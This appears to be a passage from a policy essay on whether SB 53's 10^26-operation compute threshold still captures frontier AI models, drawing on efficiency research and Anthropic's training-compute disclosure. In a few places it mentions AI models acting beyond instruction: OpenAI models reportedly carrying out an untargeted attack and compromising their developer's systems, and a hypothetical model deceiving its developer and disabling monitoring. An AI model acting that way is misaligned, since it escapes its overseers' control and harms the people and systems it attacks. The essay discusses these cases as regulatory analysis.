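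That finding exposes a weakness in AB 1864, which ties suppliers to the 2024 framework. The May version explicitly excluded later federal revisions unless the legislature adopted them, so a company might comply while missing sequences that newer software would catch. A buyer can also order from a foreign supplier that doesn't screen and have the DNA sent outside California. The law also doesn't address cyberattacks or models that escape their developers.

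AB 1864 was also an easy bill to sign. Anthropic supported it, the Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition, and the Assembly passed an earlier version 78 to 0. Newsom had vetoed a similar bill, AB 70, in 2021, mainly because its funding was unworkable, but he also questioned whether a patchwork of state and federal rules was the best way to address an international problem. AB 1864 uses an existing standard and needs no state certification program, which resolves most of the funding problem, but the concern about a patchwork still applied in 2026.

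### Getting more ability from less training

For general-purpose models, the best-known early evidence came from DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Its base model used 37 billion of its weights for each token (a fragment of text) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the compute threshold. Yet *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a difficult American high school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1.

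The same paper illustrates several ways to raise a model's ability without a larger training run. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This raised the competition score of an experimental version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Another is to use more computation when the model runs. When R1-Zero answered each problem 64 times and the researchers took its most common answer, the score rose to 86.7% with no change to the model's weights. A law that counts only training would treat the model the same at either score.

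The third is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model with about 7 billion weights on 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help. The fine-tuned model scored 55.5%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.3%. Training the small model from scratch had taken roughly 1% of the compute threshold.

These are mathematics scores, and a distilled model that does well on competition problems may do poorly on many other tasks. R1 also appeared four months after OpenAI first showed o1, so it shows a cheaper model catching up. A distilled model depends on a stronger one that somebody has already paid to train.

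*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, gives figures that support the same conclusion for more recent models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*) but scored 127 and 149.

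This is stronger evidence against a limit on loss than against SB 53's threshold, because SB 53 counts the computation spent on reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't reflect. Loss and computation also don't always move together. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Capability scores have not improved correspondingly faster, and researchers don't yet agree on why.

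### A sixfold gain every year

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly developers learn to do the same thing with less training. Comparing models across years is hard because old tests become too easy and new models rarely take them. Their method puts every model and every test on one scale, using overlaps between the tests that different models have taken:

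expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and s is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. With capability on a common scale, they estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level fell about sixfold each year.

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a model needs 5 × 10^26 operations to give dangerous help with a cyberattack. If the requirement falls sixfold each year, then after t years it is 5 × 10^26 / 6^t:

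| Years later | Operations needed | Above the 10^26 threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 1 | 8.3 × 10^25 | No |
| 2 | 1.4 × 10^25 | No |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10^24 | No |

The compute needed to train a model with the ability drops below the threshold after just under eleven months. Lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations, would delay this by only about 15 months.

The sixfold figure is uncertain, and some evidence suggests slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If those gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the ability in the example would stay above the threshold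 for about two and a half years.

But their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the threshold, and they left out reinforcement learning. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more as training grows. The small experiments therefore probably understate the gains at the frontier. Even at the slow estimated rate, a fixed threshold would become obsolete within a few years.

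### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan's post also contained the most direct evidence yet about SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and many took considerably less. He attributed this to better methods and wrote that outsiders had usually overestimated the company's training compute.

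Anthropic made some of the most capable models in the world that year, so these were not the obscure specialized models Newsom had in mind. SB 1047's supporters wanted to regulate products like these, but the bill's training-size threshold would not have covered them.

The disclosure comes from the company itself, and "most" leaves room for exceptions among the largest models. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov thought that Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, had probably exceeded the threshold. He also guessed that methods introduced in 2026 cut the necessary compute about threefold. If Fable 5 had needed 3 × 10^26 operations, a company with those methods could now match it with about 10^26, right at the threshold. If his guesses are right, a small further gain in efficiency could let a company match Fable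 5 while staying below the threshold.

### How SB 53 treats a model below the threshold

SB 53 counts the operations used in initial training and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25, which is too low for the result to be a frontier model. If the company later trains the same model for another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is a frontier model, even though no single stage reached the threshold.

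Anthropic's figure also includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification on Twitter that backslashN cited, so it is broadly comparable with the legal count. The two may not match exactly, because if Anthropic built one model by continuing to train another, the legal count would include the earlier model's operations and Kaplan's figure might not.

The definition doesn't mention some other computation that can contribute to a model's capability, such as failed experiments, the training of a stronger model used for distillation, or computation at the time of use. A company could use 5 × 10^26 operations to train a model it never releases, distill it into one that took 3 × 10^25, and sell only the smaller one. The model its customers use apparently would not be a frontier model, although the unreleased one would.

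This matters because nearly all of a large frontier developer's duties under the law, from the safety framework to incident reports, concern only its frontier models. One model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Anthropic is presumably a large one, since its revenue is far above $500 million and Kaplan's wording implies that at least some of its models passed the threshold.

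Under SB 53, a developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents with any other general-purpose model. So if a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations deceived Anthropic and disabled its monitoring, SB 53 apparently wouldn't require the company to tell the state, even if the danger was serious.

The practical loss is small for now, because Anthropic publishes detailed safety reports on its major models anyway. SB 53 was supposed to make such reports compulsory, but by Kaplan's figures they were voluntary for most of the Claude models released in the law's first year.

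The bill's final amendments caused part of this gap. In September 2025, legislators excluded models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue requirement from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Without the first change, the threshold would apply to companies instead of individual models, so a company that crossed it once would also have to produce safety reports on its smaller models.

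### The case for a first filter

The strongest argument for compute thresholds since 2024 has been that the most worrying abilities keep appearing first at a few leading developers. OpenAI's o3 outperformed most expert virologists on laboratory questions. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models also carried out the Hugging Face attack, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

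These companies also have the most computing power. Kaplan, who showed that individual models needed less compute, still called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company that can afford a run of 10^26 operations can also afford the thousands of experiments that lead to better methods, so having trained one very large model is still a fairly good sign that a company is at the frontier.

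The threshold may also give the public some warning. If a dangerous ability first appears in an expensive model, the state can learn about it before cheap models acquire it. That period is short. Epoch AI (2025), in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, estimated that a single gaming graphics card could run models as good as the previous year's best. By then, the training-compute threshold would no longer catch the models with that ability, and the state would need other defenses, such as DNA screening or better cybersecurity.

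This case is convincing for choosing which developers to watch but much less so for choosing which of their models to examine. A first filter can catch some harmless models, since later tests will clear them, but it must not miss dangerous ones, because nobody will examine the models it misses. In 2024, when no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations, it was reasonable to expect that the most capable models would soon exceed that threshold, but Anthropic's disclosure shows that some did not.

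### Capability, spending and use

Kaplan would instead measure what finished models can do. Anthropic proposes testing models' abilities, testing whether they can evade monitoring, and estimating how much of the work of building new models AI does. Its proposal also includes outside evaluators who can see inside the laboratories. This is closer to measuring "actual risks", as Newsom wanted. It also suits Anthropic, which would be free to keep improving its methods, but Kaplan's objection to a limit on loss is still sound. He warned that such a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

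A law based on capability would still need a filter, for the reasons raised in 2024. Test results come only after training, and someone must choose which models to test. One proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, combines several filters. Its measures of company scale include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million in yearly AI research spending, and 10^26 training operations. To be covered, a company must also control systems above a capability threshold set by a new state commission, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which reviews proposed initiatives for the state.

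More efficient training can cut a model's compute more easily than it can cut a company's spending, because a company that saves money on one model usually spends it on the next. A test based on research spending, like the one AVERI supported in November, would almost certainly still cover Anthropic if all its models fell below 10^26 operations. But it would help little unless the duties also applied to the company's other capable models.

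The table compares how each kind of rule would handle the two cases that a compute threshold misses.

| Basis of the rule | Capable general model below 10^26 operations | Small biology model from a university | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Missed | Missed | Efficiency gains make it obsolete |
| Tested capability | Covered, if someone tests it | Covered only with special biology tests | Results come after training |
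| Developer's spending or revenue | Covered, if duties reach all the developer's models | Missed | Ignores cheap but dangerous work |
| Use | Covered in regulated settings | Covered in regulated settings | Misses theft, escape and criminal users |
| DNA orders | Covered if the user orders DNA | Covered if the user orders DNA | Deals only with biological risks |

No row covers both cases fully, so a state worried about both needs at least two rules. One sensible pair would be to test all capable models from the leading developers, identified by spending or compute, and to apply controls like AB 1864 to small biology models. The independent testing that Newsom proposed in November could provide the capability results if legislators extend it to models below the threshold.

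California's Department of Technology must complete its first yearly review of SB 53's definitions, including the compute threshold, by 1 January 2027, less than a month after Kaplan's post. Under the law, it should aim for simple definitions that let a developer know before training whether the law applies. That favors definitions based on compute or revenue over ones based on tested capability. But the definition of a frontier model is also supposed to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and by Anthropic's figures it no longer reliably does.
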